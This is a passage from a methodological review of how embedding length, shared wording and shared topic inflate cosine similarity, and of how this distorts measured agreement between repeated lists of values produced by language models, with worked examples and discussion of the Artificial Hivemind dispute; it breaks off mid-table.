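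Xiao and colleagues explain part of this through attention, the step in which an encoder updates each token's vector by mixing in the vectors of the other tokens. The mixing weights add up to 1. The input starts with a special marker token, which appears only once no matter how many times the question is repeated. As the number of copies grows, the marker's share of the weight shrinks and the words' shares grow in proportion to what they already had.

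Suppose, with invented numbers, that a token in "what is NLP?" gives a weight of 0.20 to the marker, 0.50 to "NLP" and 0.30 to the other words. When the question is repeated 100 times, the marker's weight falls below 0.01, while the copies of "NLP" together have about 0.62 and the other words about 0.37. "NLP", already the dominant word, gains the most weight. This happens again in each layer of the encoder, so the tokens become more alike. The derivation assumes that a word's position has little effect on its vector.

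This explains why copying changes an embedding, but not why two different questions move closer together, since one should move toward "NLP" and the other toward "computer vision". A second finding by Xiao and colleagues helps explain this. Their trained encoder spread its embeddings evenly only for texts about as long as those in its training data, where 98.5 percent of the questions had fewer than 30 tokens. Copying made the questions far longer than that, and their embeddings crowded together.

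An encoder may behave differently on texts outside its usual range of lengths. Nobody would elicit a text that repeats a value statement 100 times, but one-word labels could be short enough to fall outside that range, though the experiment didn't test this.

In *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation based on attention. Attention mixes token vectors, which smooths out their differences and leaves what they have in common, much as a low-pass filter removes the rapid variations in a signal. Zhou and colleagues argue that this smoothing gets stronger as texts get longer and accumulates over the layers, so long texts end up in a narrow region of the embedding space. Their remedy adjusts the attention temperature, which controls how evenly a token spreads its attention.

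### Length or variety of content

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that longer texts usually cover more ideas, and that this variety may matter more than the word count. The paper uses "semantic shift" for how much a text's meaning changes, both between neighboring sentences and across the whole text.

In their mathematical argument, Gao and colleagues treat a text's embedding as an average of sentence vectors. If each of 1,000 such vectors is averaged with nine others chosen at random, the result is, on average, about one-tenth the original vector and nine-tenths the mean of the whole set. They prove that this kind of averaging reduces the mean distance between texts, and that averaging more vectors reduces it further.

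The proof shows only a small reduction in dot products. Its formula divides the reduction by the number of vectors in the set, so with 1,000 vectors it is less than 0.001. Cosine changes much more because it also divides by the length of the average, which shrinks as it does in the constructed model above, except that here sentences are averaged instead of words.

To separate length from variety, Gao and colleagues lengthened single sentences by repeating them, joining them to the sentences that followed, or joining them to sentences picked at random from the same collection. They embedded each resulting text as a whole and measured the mean distance between texts.

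With research abstracts and the encoder bge-large, repeating a sentence up to ten times brought the embeddings only slightly closer together. Adding the sentences that came next in the text brought them closer than repetition did, and adding random sentences had about three times the effect of repetition. The trend was similar for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Varied text therefore had a larger effect than length alone.

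In the truncation test, a longer piece of a Reddit comment contains more ideas as well as more words, so the greater variety of ideas probably explains some of the rise that Liu and Shu measured. Their result is still a warning about real texts, which seldom get longer by repeating themselves.

Repetition also had little effect on the ranking of similar texts. When Gao and colleagues repeated every sentence in the collection, a sentence's nearest neighbor almost always stayed the same. When they joined different sentences together, it stayed the same only about 70 percent of the time, and less often in longer texts. Part of that drop is not encoder error, because adding a new sentence changes a text's meaning.

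A value explanation typically names a value, describes the situation and gives a reason. By the same logic, averaging these parts would dilute the value and could move explanations of different values closer together. This is an inference, since Gao and colleagues did not test short explanations of this kind.

### Results that seem to show no effect

Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about length. He tested whether the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 records the length of a text. He had a language model write four concise and four verbose paraphrases of each of 490 paragraphs, then calculated the correlation between each number in the embedding and the paraphrase's length relative to the original.

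The correlations centered on zero and none exceeded 0.45 in size. Foland concluded that length alone was unlikely to change cosine similarity significantly. He also found no strong correlations between length and the main directions of variation in the embeddings.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If no component were related to length, the standard deviation would be only about 0.015 with 4,410 texts, or about 0.05 if we count each paragraph and its paraphrases as a single observation. Many components therefore seem to be weakly related to length, and small differences in many components can together noticeably change the cosine.

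The test also addresses a different question from the truncation test. Foland compared versions of the same paragraph, while the level effect concerns the similarity of texts that say different things. Unrelated texts could all become more similar to each other as they get longer without a paragraph becoming much less similar to its own paraphrase.

Foland's similarity scores fit a matching effect to some extent. Paraphrases close to the original length had high, stable scores, but scores fell when the lengths were very different. But a very short paraphrase may also leave something out, so the fall could reflect a real difference in meaning.

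In the comparison of whole responses described earlier, Qiu and colleagues also measured how close two responses were in character count. This measure had a correlation of only 0.075 with cosine similarity, which could be chance in a sample of 500 pairs. The human raters paid more attention to length, and their ratings of form had a correlation of 0.412 with the same measure.

This result is evidence against a strong matching effect in whole responses. It doesn't contradict the truncation test, because the measure ignores whether both responses are long or short. Two 50-word responses match in length as perfectly as two 500-word responses, so the correlation could be close to zero even if every long pair scored higher than every short pair.

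Liu and Shu's DeBERTa results contain a hint that comments of matching length look more alike, but only after centering, which subtracts the collection's mean vector from each embedding. The mean cosine was then 0.337 for comments cut to ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments seem to occupy separate regions of the embedding space. If so, two comments from the same region would look more alike than two from different regions, but Liu and Shu compared only comments of equal length, so their results can't confirm this.

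### Labels, phrases and explanations in value lists

One-word labels, ten-word phrases and 40-word explanations should not share a match threshold unless the researcher has checked that the encoder's similarity scores are comparable across those lengths. This recommendation is inferred from the experiments on texts other than value statements. The truncation test started at ten words, so it gives no figure for one-word labels. The figures for BGE differ too much between Reddit and Stack Exchange to give a standard correction.

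Mixed lengths cause the most trouble when a prompt doesn't specify a format. One run might give "honesty" and the next a sentence about why a friend deserves the truth. The similarity score for these two answers could fall below a threshold chosen for pairs of sentences, and the researcher would record a change of values when only the format had changed. Two long explanations of different values could pass the same threshold and be counted as a match.

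A prompt can prevent much of this by limiting length. For example, the limit of one to four words in *Values in the Wild* stops a run from switching between labels and paragraphs. Labels can still differ fourfold in length, so some variation remains. In the constructed model, two four-word labels for different values score 0.25, compared with 0.10 for two single words.

If every explanation in a study has 40 words, the similarity scores may be comparable with one another, but the shared length can still raise them all. Each score includes whatever baseline similarity the encoder gives to 40-word texts, and nothing in the lists would show this effect.

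Text length can distort comparisons between models or prompts. Suppose one model writes 40-word explanations and another writes 10-word phrases. If the encoder's similarity scores rise with length, the first model could appear more consistent even if both change their values equally often. Comparing only statements of similar length, as Liu and Shu did in their corrected measure, would be fairer.

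Length may be a minor concern for studies that use mpnet, as the three value projects did. Its similarity scores hardly changed with text length on Reddit, and on Stack Exchange they fell as texts got longer, over the range of lengths that covers most value explanations. If the same happens with value lists, longer explanations would make runs look slightly less consistent.

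## Why different answers to the same question already score high

Shared wording, grammar and length can each raise the cosine similarity between two texts. Answers to the same prompt usually share all three, along with a topic, so a researcher needs to know how similar such answers are when they express different ideas. The typical cosine for these pairs is the same-prompt floor. The best measurements of it come from a dispute about whether language models have become too alike, and they cover metaphors, tips, short essays and similar texts, not value statements.

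### The claim of an Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much models' answers vary when a question has many good answers. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and had more than 70 models answer each prompt 50 times. They embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the cosine similarities between each model's 50 answers to the same prompt.

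In 79 percent of these sets of 50, the average similarity exceeded 0.8. A fuller table in the appendix, which includes many small models, gives about 70 percent overall, ranging from 20 percent for the tiny Qwen2-0.5B to 92 percent for Qwen-Max. Different models also gave similar answers. Answers from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with each other and 0.75 with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues called the pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that it could narrow human creativity.

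To show that 0.8 is high, Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to different prompts, which scored 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, repeated this comparison using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the models. The median similarity was about 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8.

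They also collected new metaphors from 15 mostly newer models. The average cosine similarity between metaphors from the same model was 0.805, so the two teams agree on the measurement but interpret it differently.

Two answers to different prompts might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. These texts share no topic, vocabulary or format. Two answers to the same prompt will be more alike than that if they stay on topic, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

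A null baseline is the similarity score for pairs of answers that lack the agreement being measured. Answers to different prompts lack agreement about ideas, but they also lack the other similarities that a shared prompt produces, such as wording and length. So when answers to the same prompt score far above this baseline, the difference could come from agreement about ideas or from the shared prompt.

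### Same prompt, different ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues used two methods to find pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief.

The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN grouped the answers to each of 50 prompts by how close their embeddings were, and the team then measured cosines between answers in different groups. HDBSCAN gave usable groups for only 16 prompts. For the other 34, it found too few or too many groups or labeled over half the answers as noise, so the team used a second algorithm set to produce five groups.

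Claude Fable 5, a language model, read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer to one core idea. It used only the text, not embeddings, and had not written any of the answers.

| Pairs compared | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters (50 prompts) | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas (15 prompts) | 0.703 | 20% |

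Under clustering, 61 percent of the different-idea pairs also exceeded 0.7, as did 54 percent under the labels. Answers with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, can therefore easily pass a threshold that looks high compared with 0.11.

The formula for the shared component shows how much the choice of baseline matters. With a shared component of 0.11, two answers need a content cosine of about 0.78 to score 0.8. With one of 0.723, they need only about 0.28. (This assumes that different ideas have unrelated content once we remove the shared part, which is a simplification.)

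The clustering method is partly circular because it groups texts using the same embeddings that supply the cosines, so two texts count as different ideas when the encoder places them apart. This probably favors pairs with low cosines, although splitting one idea into several groups would have the opposite effect. The number of groups in the second algorithm made little difference, with a median of 0.715 for three groups and 0.728 for eight.

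The labels avoid this circularity, and their median is only 0.02 lower. That agreement is the best reason to trust a figure of about 0.7. But the labels depend on how finely the labeller divides ideas. If the labeller counts a river and an ocean tide as two ideas, the floor rises because it now includes a pair that many readers would call one idea.

The floor also varied widely between prompts, from 0.26 to 0.90 under clustering and from 0.33 to 0.81 under the labels, so a median of 0.7 is a poor guide to any single prompt. Some of the variation probably reflects how open-ended each prompt is. The collection the prompts come from includes a request to paraphrase a given sentence, which allows far less variety than a request for any metaphor.

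Within a prompt, cosine carries some information about whether two answers share an idea. If we pick one pair of answers with the same idea and one pair with different ideas, the same-idea pair has the higher cosine about 73 percent of the time (the median across the 15 labelled prompts), compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### How much of the effect survives

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to make answers more varied, and reported that 61.2 percent of response pairs still exceeded 0.8. That is 1.9 and 3.1 times the 32 and 20 percent for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the original same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and they accept that this remaining effect is real.

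Repeated ideas would produce such a surplus, and the time metaphors contain many. Claude Fable 5 labelled what each answer in the shared data compares time to, and 90.2 percent of the answers included a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but only 3.3 percent of these answers mention weaving. The answers are heavily concentrated on one idea, with many rare alternatives. An average cosine can't distinguish that pattern from a set of uniformly mild rewordings.

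The two- to threefold ratio is only approximate. The 61.2 percent seems to count averages, each taken over one model's answers to a prompt, although Jiang and colleagues refer to response pairs. The 32 and 20 percent count individual pairs from a pool that mixes 43 models. If the 61.2 percent does count averages, a closer comparison is the share of prompts whose floor exceeds 0.8, which was 11 of 50 under clustering and 1 of 15 under the labels. The gap remains there too, but its size is uncertain.

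Part of the gap may also come from comparing a model with itself. The 0.75 similarity between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only slightly above the floor, although the two figures come from different sets of models and prompts.

A second measure of convergence has a similar problem. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and selected the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. If the models' answers never overlapped, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the number expected if the answers were completely mixed. A random draw of 50 answers would miss any given model with a probability of about 0.125, so it would include about 21.9 models on average (25 × 0.875). Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what number a set of truly diverse writers would produce.

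These prompts also lack a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowdworkers for three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use the answers. A baseline matters because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a model that favors rivers may be imitating them.

Human comparisons exist for other tasks. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' responses to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for response structure. This makes real convergence more plausible, but it doesn't show how far above the human level the Hivemind scores are.

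### What the floor contains

A model's habitual style seems to add almost nothing to similarity when answers don't share a topic. For answers to different prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of 0.111 when the answers came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. If style alone raised similarity much, the same-model figure would be clearly higher.

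Style could still matter among answers on the same topic, because many stock phrases are specific to a topic. In Jiang and colleagues' paraphrase experiment, for example, many answers to one prompt use the word "profound" in their opening sentence. The result also doesn't rule out an effect from prompt templates, because a general style is much looser than a required opening that repeats the same words in every value statement.

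The exact wording of the prompt seems to matter less than the task it sets. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, then collected answers from 42 models. The average cosine similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to a prompt and answers to its paraphrases. Most of the similarity must come from the task, the topic or repeated ideas, so rewording an elicitation prompt is unlikely to remove this baseline similarity.

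Jiang and colleagues also asked people how many reasonable answers each prompt allows. For prompts where at least one person said more than 20, the average cosine between answers was 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the rest. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models don't necessarily give more varied answers when they have more freedom. A high floor could also explain the small difference, because even quite different answers would have a high cosine.

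Some content recurs because every good answer needs it. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this content in mathematics and called it shared scaffolding, which includes restated conditions, common first steps and the format of the final answer. For each of 80 pairs of correct solutions, two people with engineering backgrounds judged whether the solutions used the same approach. The researchers then compared these judgments with cosine distances from a Qwen3 encoder and with a simple measure of word overlap.

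Solutions to a typical problem shared about 61 percent of their words. On problems with more overlap than that, both measures became much worse at distinguishing approaches. When Lee, Kim and colleagues lightly reworded solutions without changing the approach, pairs with the same approach ended up farther apart than pairs with different approaches.

Explanations of values plausibly resemble each other as solutions to the same mathematics problem do, because each one has to mention the dilemma. The analogy is imperfect, since a solution to a mathematics problem is much longer than a value statement.

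### Shared topic, shared form and the same value

Suppose a model is given a case about a doctor with a patient's worrying test result, and it lists two values: "protect the patient's privacy" and "tell the patient the truth". These statements are similar for two reasons, neither of which makes them the same value.

Both statements concern what a doctor owes a patient, and topic is part of a statement's meaning. An encoder should therefore place them closer to each other than to a statement about fishing quotas. Any two values named for the same dilemma should have some similarity.

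Both are also short commands that begin with a verb and contain "the patient". If we count "patient's" as "patient", the cosine between their word-count vectors is 3/(2 × √7), or 0.57.

Truthfulness and privacy are different values, because a doctor can honor either one without the other. A doctor who gives a patient's test result to both the patient and the patient's employer has been truthful but has violated the patient's privacy. Hiding the result from everyone, including the patient, protects privacy but withholds the truth.

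Privacy and truthfulness are both familiar principles of medical ethics, and both govern who gets to know something, so a measure of relatedness should score them as related. But two statements can be closely related without naming the same value. A researcher who uses the score to decide whether they do will count related values as matches when comparing lists.

Invented variants help to separate topic, form and value. The table compares each with "protect the patient's privacy".

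| Statement | Same topic | Same form | Same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient the truth | yes | yes | no |
| Doctors owe honest answers to the people they treat | yes | no | no |
| Tell the voter the truth | no | yes | no |
| What a doctor learns about someone should go no further | yes | no | yes |
| Protect the voter's privacy | no | yes | yes |

If the first statement scores higher than the second, the difference is a rough estimate of how much shared form adds when the topic is the same and the values differ. The difference between the first and third gives a similar estimate for shared topic. These estimates can't be exact, because the repeated word "patient" is both shared wording and a sign of the shared topic.

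The fourth statement is the hardest test because it expresses the same value as the original but shares almost none of its words. If it scores lower than "Tell the patient the truth", no threshold can accept the true match and reject the false one.

### Measuring the floor for value statements

No published study appears to have measured the same-prompt floor for value statements. The figures of 0.70 and 0.72 are unsuitable as a correction because they come from whole responses to varied prompts and from one encoder, while the three value projects used a different encoder, mpnet. The floor could be much lower for labels of one to four words, which leave little room for shared phrasing, and higher for explanations that all retell the same dilemma.

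It would not be difficult to measure the floor, which is how similar statements score when they answer the same question but name different values. A researcher could collect many runs for each of several dilemmas, pair statements from different runs on the same dilemma, and ask people whether each pair names the same value, related values or unrelated ones. The judges should not see the cosine similarities. The researcher can then take the pairs judged related or unrelated and calculate their median similarity and the share above the intended match threshold.

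The researcher should sample the pairs at random or correct for how they were chosen. Sampling only the closest pairs would overestimate the floor.

In the mathematics study, the two judges disagreed on 20 percent of pairs, even though they had a written definition of what counts as a different approach. Values may be harder to judge, because it's debatable whether "honesty" and "transparency" are one value or two. The researcher needs a rule for such cases before the judging starts, since finer distinctions move close pairs into the different-value group and raise the floor. Having the judges rate meaning and form separately, as Qiu and colleagues did for whole responses, would also help.

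The researcher should report results separately for each dilemma, because the floor varied widely between prompts in the Hivemind data, and should also give separate figures for labels and explanations. To find out how much of the floor comes from form, the researcher could rewrite the same statements in several forms, as in the table above, and embed them again. If the floor falls sharply when the wording varies but the values and the dilemma stay the same, most of it was due to form. If it hardly changes, the shared topic is the more likely explanation, and cleaning up the wording will not help much.

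## From inflated pairs to inflated agreement between runs

Researchers who compare repeated answers usually report how well two lists agree, not the cosine for each pair of statements. The agreement figure depends on their matching rule. They may count a value as repeated if its best match in the other list passes a threshold, and may also require that each statement match only once. Or they may average the best cosines, or embed each whole list as one text.

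Inflated cosines raise measured agreement between runs under all of these rules, but by different amounts. The worked examples below use invented numbers because no published study appears to have measured this effect on value lists.

### One shared value, three matches

Suppose run A writes a short sentence about each of fairness, privacy and honesty, and run B does the same for fairness, loyalty and safety. The two sentences about fairness use different words, so their cosine similarity is 0.90 instead of 1.

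| Run A \ Run B | fairness | loyalty | safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| fairness | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| privacy | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| honesty | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Only fairness appears in both lists, so the true agreement is 1 of 3. The other eight pairs contain different values, but their cosine similarities average about 0.72, and six are at least 0.70.

With a match threshold of 0.70, the best-match rule pairs fairness with fairness, privacy with safety, and honesty with loyalty, so all three values count as matched. *LLM-TA* (2025), a study of interviews with parents of children with heart disease, uses this type of rule to compare themes found by people with themes found by a model. Its "hit rate" is the share of human themes that have a sufficiently similar model theme.

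One-to-one matching also gives 3 of 3, because the three best matches are different statements. At a threshold of 0.80, both rules give 1 of 3. That threshold works here only because the true pair scores far above the false ones. If the two fairness sentences had scored 0.73, no threshold could have accepted them and rejected honesty and loyalty.

One-to-one matching can also break up a true match. Without honesty and safety, the example has fairness and privacy in run A and fairness and loyalty in run B. The two fairness statements score 0.90, but privacy and loyalty score 0.69, which is below the 0.70 threshold. A rule that maximizes the number of matches will therefore pair fairness with loyalty (0.72) and privacy with fairness (0.71). The resulting agreement is 2 of 2, although both matches are false.

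Bagal and colleagues apply the threshold before they match themes, so their method has this risk. *Position* (2025), a paper on analyzing clinical transcripts, proposes finding the assignment with the highest total similarity and reporting how many themes have a match above a threshold. If the researcher applies the threshold only after the assignment, the small example gives the correct result. The correct pairing has the higher total (0.90 + 0.69 = 1.59, against 1.43), and the threshold then removes the pair of privacy and loyalty, leaving 1 match of 2. This order protects true matches better, but it would still give 3 of 3 for the full example.

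### Averages and whole-list embeddings

Mean best-match cosine needs no threshold. For each statement in one list, the researcher finds the highest cosine with any statement in the other list, then averages these highest values. *Auto-TA* (2025), another paper on themes in text, does this in both directions and averages the two results.

In the three-by-three example, the maxima are 0.90, 0.74 and 0.75 in either direction, so the score is 0.80. A reader could easily take this to mean that the lists mostly agree. To see what it means, let r be the share of values that truly recur, T the average cosine of their matches, and F the average best cosine for values with no true partner. Then

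mean best-match cosine = r · T + (1 − r) · F

Here T is 0.90 and F is 0.745, so two lists with the same values would score 0.90 and two lists with no shared values would score 0.745. A score of 0.80 is about one-third of the way from F to T, which matches the true agreement, but nobody can work this out without knowing T and F.

F is also higher than the typical cosine between different values, because it averages the best of several candidates. Suppose false pairs have independent, normally distributed cosines with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of three then averages 0.74, the best of ten 0.78 and the best of thirty 0.80. Longer lists therefore raise the score even if no values recur.

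Embedding each list as one text inflates the score most. As a rough model, suppose the embedding of a list points in the same direction as the average of its n statement embeddings. Each statement has a share a of its squared length in the common direction. Statements of the same value have identical content vectors, and those of different values have perpendicular ones. Then

cosine between lists = (a + (1 − a) · r/n) / (a + (1 − a)/n)

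The numerator is the average over all n² pairs of statements from the two lists. Every pair contributes a, but only the rn pairs that name the same value also contribute content. The denominator is the squared length of each list's average vector.

With a = 0.6 and ten values per list, two lists with no values in common score 0.94, and two lists that share four values score 0.96. Even when a is only 0.11, lists with no values in common score 0.55. The scores are high because averaging ten statements dilutes their separate contents but leaves the shared component intact. Real encoders don't simply average the items in a list, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than predict actual scores.

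*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports a whole-document score of this kind for a tool that reorganizes model cards, which are documents describing AI models. Across three runs, the median similarity of the full documents was 0.97, and 87.5 percent of sections and subsections scored at least 0.90. The paper presents this as evidence that the tool reliably preserves meaning.

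That may be true, since each run starts from the same source text and should keep most of it. But a whole-text score can stay high even when a run drops an item, so it is a poor choice for value lists.

### How list length multiplies false matches

Suppose a false pair passes the threshold with probability p. A value with no true partner fails to match one candidate with probability 1 − p. If the pairs are independent, it fails to match all m candidates with probability (1 − p)^m, so

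probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With ten candidates, a pass rate of 0.05 gives a 0.40 chance of a false match, and a pass rate of 0.20 gives a 0.89 chance. The higher rate is plausible, since 20 percent of answers with different labelled ideas exceeded 0.8 in the Hivemind data, although those were whole responses.

If 4 of 10 values truly recur and all 4 match, the reported agreement under the best-match rule is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 at the lower rate and 0.94 at the higher. The table keeps true agreement at 40 percent and varies only list length.

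| Values in each list | Reported agreement, p = 0.05 | Reported agreement, p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

A researcher who asks for 20 values instead of 5 could therefore report a large gain in stability that comes entirely from the extra candidates. One-to-one matching reduces the problem. If the four true pairs in the ten-value lists stay matched, each of the other six values has only six candidates left. Average agreement is then at most 0.56 or 0.84, and slightly less when two values match the same candidate.

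List length probably affects some published overlap figures. In an analysis of 500 dilemmas, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* counts a human or model consideration as shared if its cosine similarity with any consideration from the other source is at least 0.70. Before any check by a language model, 53.5 percent of 4,787 human considerations overlap with a model one, but only 17.3 percent of 25,373 model considerations overlap with a human one.

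These totals average about 10 human and 51 model concepts per dilemma. If concepts are compared only within each dilemma, a human concept has about five times as many chances of a match as a model concept. The formula gives 53.5 percent for human concepts with a pass rate of 1.5 percent per pair, and 17.3 percent for model concepts with a rate of 2.0 percent. Similar pass rates could therefore produce both overlap figures, despite the large gap between them.

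This calculation doesn't show that the matches are false, because true matches would also make up a smaller share of the longer list. The paper warns that pairs above 0.70 may still differ in meaning. Its main count of considerations unique to one side requires a language model's judgment to match the cosine result.

### Why real pairs are not independent

The formula treats every comparison as independent, with the same chance of passing. In a real list, the ten comparisons for one value all involve the same statement. A generic statement, such as "respect for the people involved", may be close to nearly everything in the other list, while an unusual one may be close to nothing.

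Uneven pass rates lower the number of values that get a false match. Suppose half of the unmatched values have a pass rate of 0.40 and the other half a rate of 0. The average is still 0.20, but only about half get a false match, compared with 89 percent when the rate is uniform. Reported agreement falls from 0.94 to 0.70, which is still far above the true 0.40.

Other kinds of dependence can raise the figure. A model that avoids repeating itself may spread its ten values across the whole topic, so any value from the other run is likely to be close to one of them. Pass rates also differ between dilemmas, just as the same-prompt floor differed between prompts. In some dilemmas nearly every value could have a false match, and an average over all dilemmas would hide this.

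The formula therefore shows how quickly false matches can accumulate, but researchers shouldn't use it to subtract them from a published figure. A researcher who has judged which pairs are false can skip the formula and count how many unmatched values actually have a false match.

### Merging values within a list

Researchers often merge near-duplicates within each list before they compare lists, so that "honesty" and "truthfulness" don't count as two values. If they also use cosine similarity to find these duplicates, the same inflation can lead them to merge distinct values.

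Suppose run A lists privacy, truthfulness, fairness and kindness, and run B lists privacy, fairness, kindness and loyalty. Three of A's four values recur in B, so agreement is 0.75. Now suppose the merging step combines privacy and truthfulness in run A because both sentences describe what a doctor owes a patient. A now has three items, all of which have a match in B, so agreement rises to 1.00. There are still three matches, but truthfulness no longer counts separately in the denominator, so the score doesn't reflect its absence from run B.

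Merging can also lower agreement. If run B had instead listed privacy, truthfulness, loyalty and safety, it would have shared two of run A's four values. Merging privacy and truthfulness in both lists leaves one match among three items, so agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The direction of the error depends on whether the merged values were shared, which makes the error hard to correct afterwards.

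The analysis of moral considerations described above uses a similarity threshold of 0.70 both to merge concepts within each side and to match them across sides. Merging reduced the 11,450 human-written criteria that came with the dilemmas to 4,787 concepts, a drop of 58 percent. Some of these merges are surely correct, since several criteria for one dilemma may make the same point. But the share of wrong merges is unknown, and every later percentage uses the merged total as its denominator.

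Evidence from value expressions suggests that the boundaries are hard to find with embeddings alone. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) extracted 3,783 value expressions from people's and language models' explanations of their moral judgments. Many, such as "emotional well-being of Michael" and "emotional well-being of your brother", differed only in details of the situation, so some had to be merged.

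They embedded the expressions and grouped them into 73 clusters. Their best silhouette score, which compares an item's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster, was only 0.09. A score near 1 means the clusters are clearly separated, and a score near 0 means items lie near a boundary. Five annotators then moved expressions, removed incoherent entries and combined overlapping groups, which left 60 values. Four of the five proposed the same final taxonomy, so people could agree on distinctions that were only weakly present in the embeddings.

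A grouping broad enough to describe a large collection may be too coarse for comparing runs. Huang and colleagues grouped their 3,307 values into 266 first-level clusters, or about 12 values per cluster. They also note that autonomy differs by context, with "patient autonomy" concerning ethical limits in healthcare and "team autonomy" concerning performance at work. If one run named the patient's autonomy and the next named the medical team's, merging them would hide a substantial change.

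### Comparing differently worded prompts

To test whether a model's values depend on how the question is worded, a researcher might compare agreement between runs of one prompt with agreement between runs of two different prompts. The second figure may be lower even if the new wording didn't change the values, because two prompts may produce different sentence patterns, lengths and stock phrases, so the statements lose some of the similarity that came from shared form.

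In the ten-value example, suppose 4 values recur in both comparisons, but a false pair passes with probability 0.20 when the runs share a prompt and 0.05 when they use different prompts. Best-match agreement then falls from 0.94 to 0.64. A researcher could report a 30-point effect of prompt wording even though the values are equally stable in both comparisons. True matches may also fall below the threshold when their wording differs, which would widen the gap.

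Prompt sensitivity can be real despite this confound. *When Stability Fails* (2026) studied lists of genes that language models selected from experimental data. Genes have exact identifiers, so the paper could compare the lists without embeddings. Repeated runs of the same prompt often agreed closely, but small changes in wording frequently changed the selected genes substantially. Some of the prompts differed in whether they emphasized effect size or statistical significance, which arguably changes the task as well as the wording.

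Nair and Wang's *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) is more closely related to values and also avoids cosine matching. They asked models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about everyday dilemmas and public issues, with the arguments for the most preferred values first. GPT-4o assigned each argument to values from a fixed list of 301. Nair and Wang estimated how strongly a model preferred each value by averaging the value's position across responses, then correlated these preferences between settings.

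Preferences from the 10- and 20-argument prompts agreed more closely with each other than with those from the 5-argument prompt. Shared phrasing can't raise these correlations through an embedding, but GPT-4o's coding could still depend on how a model worded its arguments. The correlations describe preferences over a whole dataset, so they don't show whether two lists for one dilemma contain the same values.

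*SaGE* (2024) measures moral consistency by paraphrasing a moral question several times, collecting one answer to each version, and deriving a rule of thumb from each answer. It then computes a consistency score from the embeddings of these rules. Some of the variation between answers would occur even if the question stayed the same, so the score mixes ordinary variation with the effect of paraphrasing and can make the model look less consistent across paraphrases than it is. If the rules all follow a similar sentence pattern, that pattern could have the opposite effect and make the model look more consistent than it is.

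A fairer test would run every prompt several times and require the same output format. A drop in agreement across prompts would then be better evidence of a change in values, although the prompts could still encourage different phrasing.

### What published consistency scores support

The study by Kilov and colleagues is the closest published case to a run comparison for values. They asked models to list the morally relevant features of a case with and without irrelevant noise. They mention one vector per response, but they also report taking the maximum score for each feature and averaging over features. They calculated scores in both directions, which would be pointless for a single cosine between two vectors, so the measure seems to be mean best-match cosine.

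The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. To set a floor for each model, Kilov and colleagues compared its responses across 500 random pairs of unrelated cases. The floors were between 0.57 and 0.69. These responses all answer the same request, so the floors include some similarity from shared form. They don't include the similarity between two different features of one case that comes from shared details, such as the people and events involved.

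Suppose a model scores 0.83 and true matches average 0.90, an invented figure. If features without a true partner have a best cosine of 0.61, the earlier formula implies that about 76 percent of features recur. If their best cosine is 0.75 because they concern the same case, it implies only about 53 percent. The published scores are compatible with either percentage.

Kilov and colleagues also pooled the features from three responses to each version of a case. Pooling gives each feature more possible matches and hides differences among the three responses. The scores therefore measure agreement between pooled lists rather than between individual runs.

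They checked the measure on a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and several of its scores fell to about 0.61 or lower, so the measure can detect a severe failure. It is less clear whether it can detect when one relevant feature replaces another from the same case. They acknowledge that a model producing generic, template-like lists would score as perfectly stable, and that changes in the number of features might reflect moral shifts that the measure misses.

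Their results are reasonable evidence that the noise didn't make the models discuss a different moral problem, but weak evidence that the models kept naming the same individual features.

Bagal and colleagues kept the same answers and embeddings but changed the threshold for matching customer-feedback themes, which helps show how much a result depends on the threshold. The table gives overlap as 1 minus their churn figures for 1,000 feedback records. The second system draws its themes from a stored taxonomy.

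| Match threshold | Overlap, Claude Fable 5 alone | Overlap, system with a stored taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
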